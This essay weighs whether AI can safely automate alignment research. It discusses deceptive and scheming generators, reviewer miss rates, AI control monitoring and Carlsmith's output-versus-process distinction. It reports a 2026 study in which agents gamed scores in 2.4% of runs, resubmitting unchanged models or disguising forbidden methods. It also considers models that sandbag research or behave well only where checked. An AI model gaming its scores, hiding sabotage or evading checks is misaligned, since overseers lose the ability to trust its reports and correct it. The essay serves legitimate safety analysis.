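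Companies already manage careless and hostile employees partly by reviewing work, restricting access and dismissing people they catch. One defender of checking thinks a software company could probably keep up its output even if it could trust only one in thirty employees, as long as it knew which ones.

Critics can question the comparison between a hostile programmer and a deceptive AI. A hostile programmer is usually no more capable than the colleagues who review his work, whereas a future AI might be more capable than its reviewers. A developer that withdraws a model may lose most of its workforce rather than one programmer, so it has a reason to explain the incident away. Companies also often can't tell who was at fault. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. When it fails, finding out which part was bad could be a large project.

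Developers who catch a deceptive model still don't have an honest one. Yudkowsky expects that if one company refused to run a system it had caught planning to kill people, another company would build one within about two years. That OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a deceptive model, but it doesn't show what competitors will do.

The reply about detection works worst when the first undetected failure is also the last. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that a sensible overseer would allow for some probability that an AI is misaligned, give it tasks that are easy to check and act on its work only when the expected benefit is positive. Let M be the probability that the AI is deceptive, m the reviewer's miss rate against it, g the gain from accepting good work and d the damage from accepting sabotage. Suppose that she accepts all good work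 and that a deceptive AI always sabotages its work. Using the AI is then worthwhile when:

(1 − M) × g > M × m × d

With M at 5% and m at 90%, the damage can be up to 21 times the gain. Many programs would meet that condition. Giving a powerful model control over its successors' training might not, because if the model disempowered humanity, no later gain could make up for it.

The defenders answer that companies can make fewer decisions that can't be undone by testing a program on a few accounts, keeping backups and expanding its access slowly. But a deceptive AI could behave well until it reaches such a decision, so a gradual rollout helps only if some earlier step reveals what the AI would do later.

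### Assuming the worst as a method

Researchers can study deceptive generators without predicting that future models will be deceptive. They want checks that work whether or not a model is honest, just as a bank might hire a safe-breaker to test its vault without suspecting its customers of theft.

The risk from deception has three parts:

risk = probability that the generator is deceptive × miss rate against it × damage

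A forecast estimates how likely the generator is to be deceptive, while a worst-case test measures how often deception gets past reviewers. If a team told to hide errors gets 60% of them past reviewers, that doesn't mean 60% of AI research contains hidden errors. If the chance that the generator is deceptive is only 1%, multiplying the two gives 0.6%. Someone who believes that chance is 50% would get 30% from the same test result.

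Bowkis and colleagues propose a test for alignment research. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would look for them using AI. The researchers would record which errors the second team missed and how serious they were.

For these experiments, researchers need work whose quality they already know. They could use sandwiching, in which experts grade the work that non-experts supervise, or research that other people completed after the model's training cutoff. Researchers in AI control, a related field, already test monitoring methods against models that imitate a misaligned AI.

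Even reviewers who catch everything in these tests have shown only that they can beat this team and this model. A more capable generator might use tricks that nobody on the team thought of, so "worst case" here means the worst that the researchers managed to produce. Assuming the worst might also lead developers to reject a method that would work well with the systems they have.

### Checking the work and checking where it came from

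In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an AI's output, such as a paper, and evaluating the process that produced it, which includes the AI and how developers trained it. Reviewers can do both. When the engineer reads the password program, she is evaluating an output. She can also evaluate the process by studying how the same generator behaved on programs she could test thoroughly, and asking whether it will behave the same way on this one.

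Carlsmith thinks the second approach can be very powerful if the model isn't scheming, even when nobody can read its internal activity. A scheming model could choose to do honest work only where people can check it, so its good record there would be no evidence about the rest of its work. It might also avoid doing good research it was capable of, and no reviewer would notice this by reading its papers.

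The best reason to treat deception as a special case is that developers may no longer be able to use a strong check on one task to learn about another where their checks are weak, as they can with an honest generator. They would then need a strong check on every output that matters. Carlsmith considers getting good alignment research from a scheming model "quite scary" for this reason. *Automation collapse* describes a similar problem. If people don't understand how an AI did its safety research, they need a good reason to trust the entire system that produced it. But if they had one, they would already know how to build a capable AI that is safe.

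How strong a check on the output can be depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith describes three kinds:

| Kind of research | How people judge it |
|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | They see whether a measurement improved |
| Normal science | They run experiments and check the mathematics |
| Conceptual research | They mostly have to think about whether the argument is right |

He is hopeful about automating the first two, including much of alignment research. People have a worse record of settling conceptual questions, such as those in philosophy. He plans to have AI do a lot of experimental research on checking itself, then use the results to help judge conceptual work.

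A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* is less hopeful, and thinks alignment research could be inherently harder to automate than work on making AI more capable, however much effort people put in. The commenter argues that developers of more capable AI can fall back on measures such as revenue and can try again after a failure, while alignment research ultimately depends on human judgement, which can be wrong, and may not allow a second attempt.

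### A test case from August 2026

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from an Anthropic fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the part of the plan where success is easiest to measure. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known faults in small AI models, such as agreeing with a user's false beliefs or stating falsehoods under pressure. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour and saw its score.

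The score on each test was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closed:

share closed = (new result − old result) / (1 − old result)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would close half the gap. The agents had three to five tests per fault, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. A method therefore scored zero if it brought no improvement on even a single test.

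For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further study worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains didn't carry over to other tests. That result is expected when methods are selected against a narrow check, and it shows that a more varied check can help a lot.

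The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers proposed any. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults in an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting Opus model scored 65% for alignment in an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A chain of trusted models would require this kind of step. But the audit covered only those ten faults, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

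A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs. In most of these runs, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, while in some it had tried to disguise a forbidden method. The true figure may be higher, because Opus 4.8 also confirmed the suspected cases and may share the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more reward-seeking researcher might tamper with the scoring. The study therefore shows that measured results can keep a mostly cooperative generator useful, but it doesn't show what a determined deceiver could get past the same checks.

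Conceptual work would be harder to check this way. An earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described the judge as "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human". The revised paper is right to drop that phrase, because people had to choose the benchmarks and decide that they measured the right things.

Suppose an agent claims that its cure for lying in a small model would also work on a far more capable model with a plan to deceive. Nobody can safely build the dangerous model to test the claim, so someone has to judge the argument. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to research like this. When the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study worked on open-ended questions, the experts rejected both papers.

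### What would change each side's mind

The most useful evidence would come from the hidden-error test that Bowkis and colleagues propose, with a strong model that can practise against the reviewers. If reviewers with AI help still caught nearly all the serious errors, including conceptual ones, critics would have to concede that people can check work from a deceptive generator of that ability. They could still doubt that this holds for a much more capable one.

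If checkers missed most of the errors despite having plenty of time and good critics, defenders would have to concede that their plan depends on the generator being honest. Training would then have to make it honest, and the circularity objection would become much more serious.

Researchers could test both sides' claims without any deception by having reviewers judge conceptual research whose correct answers are already known. If reviewers accepted honest but wrong arguments about as often as correct ones, that would refute both the defenders' claim that people can judge such work reliably and the critics' claim that only deception matters, since honest agents could then lead people to trust a dangerous model.

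How companies respond after catching a model deceiving them is also evidence. If they repeatedly stopped using such models until they understood the cause, critics who expect competition to override any warning would have to reconsider. If they instead retrained each model until it passed the same tests, defenders could no longer assume that detecting one deception is enough.
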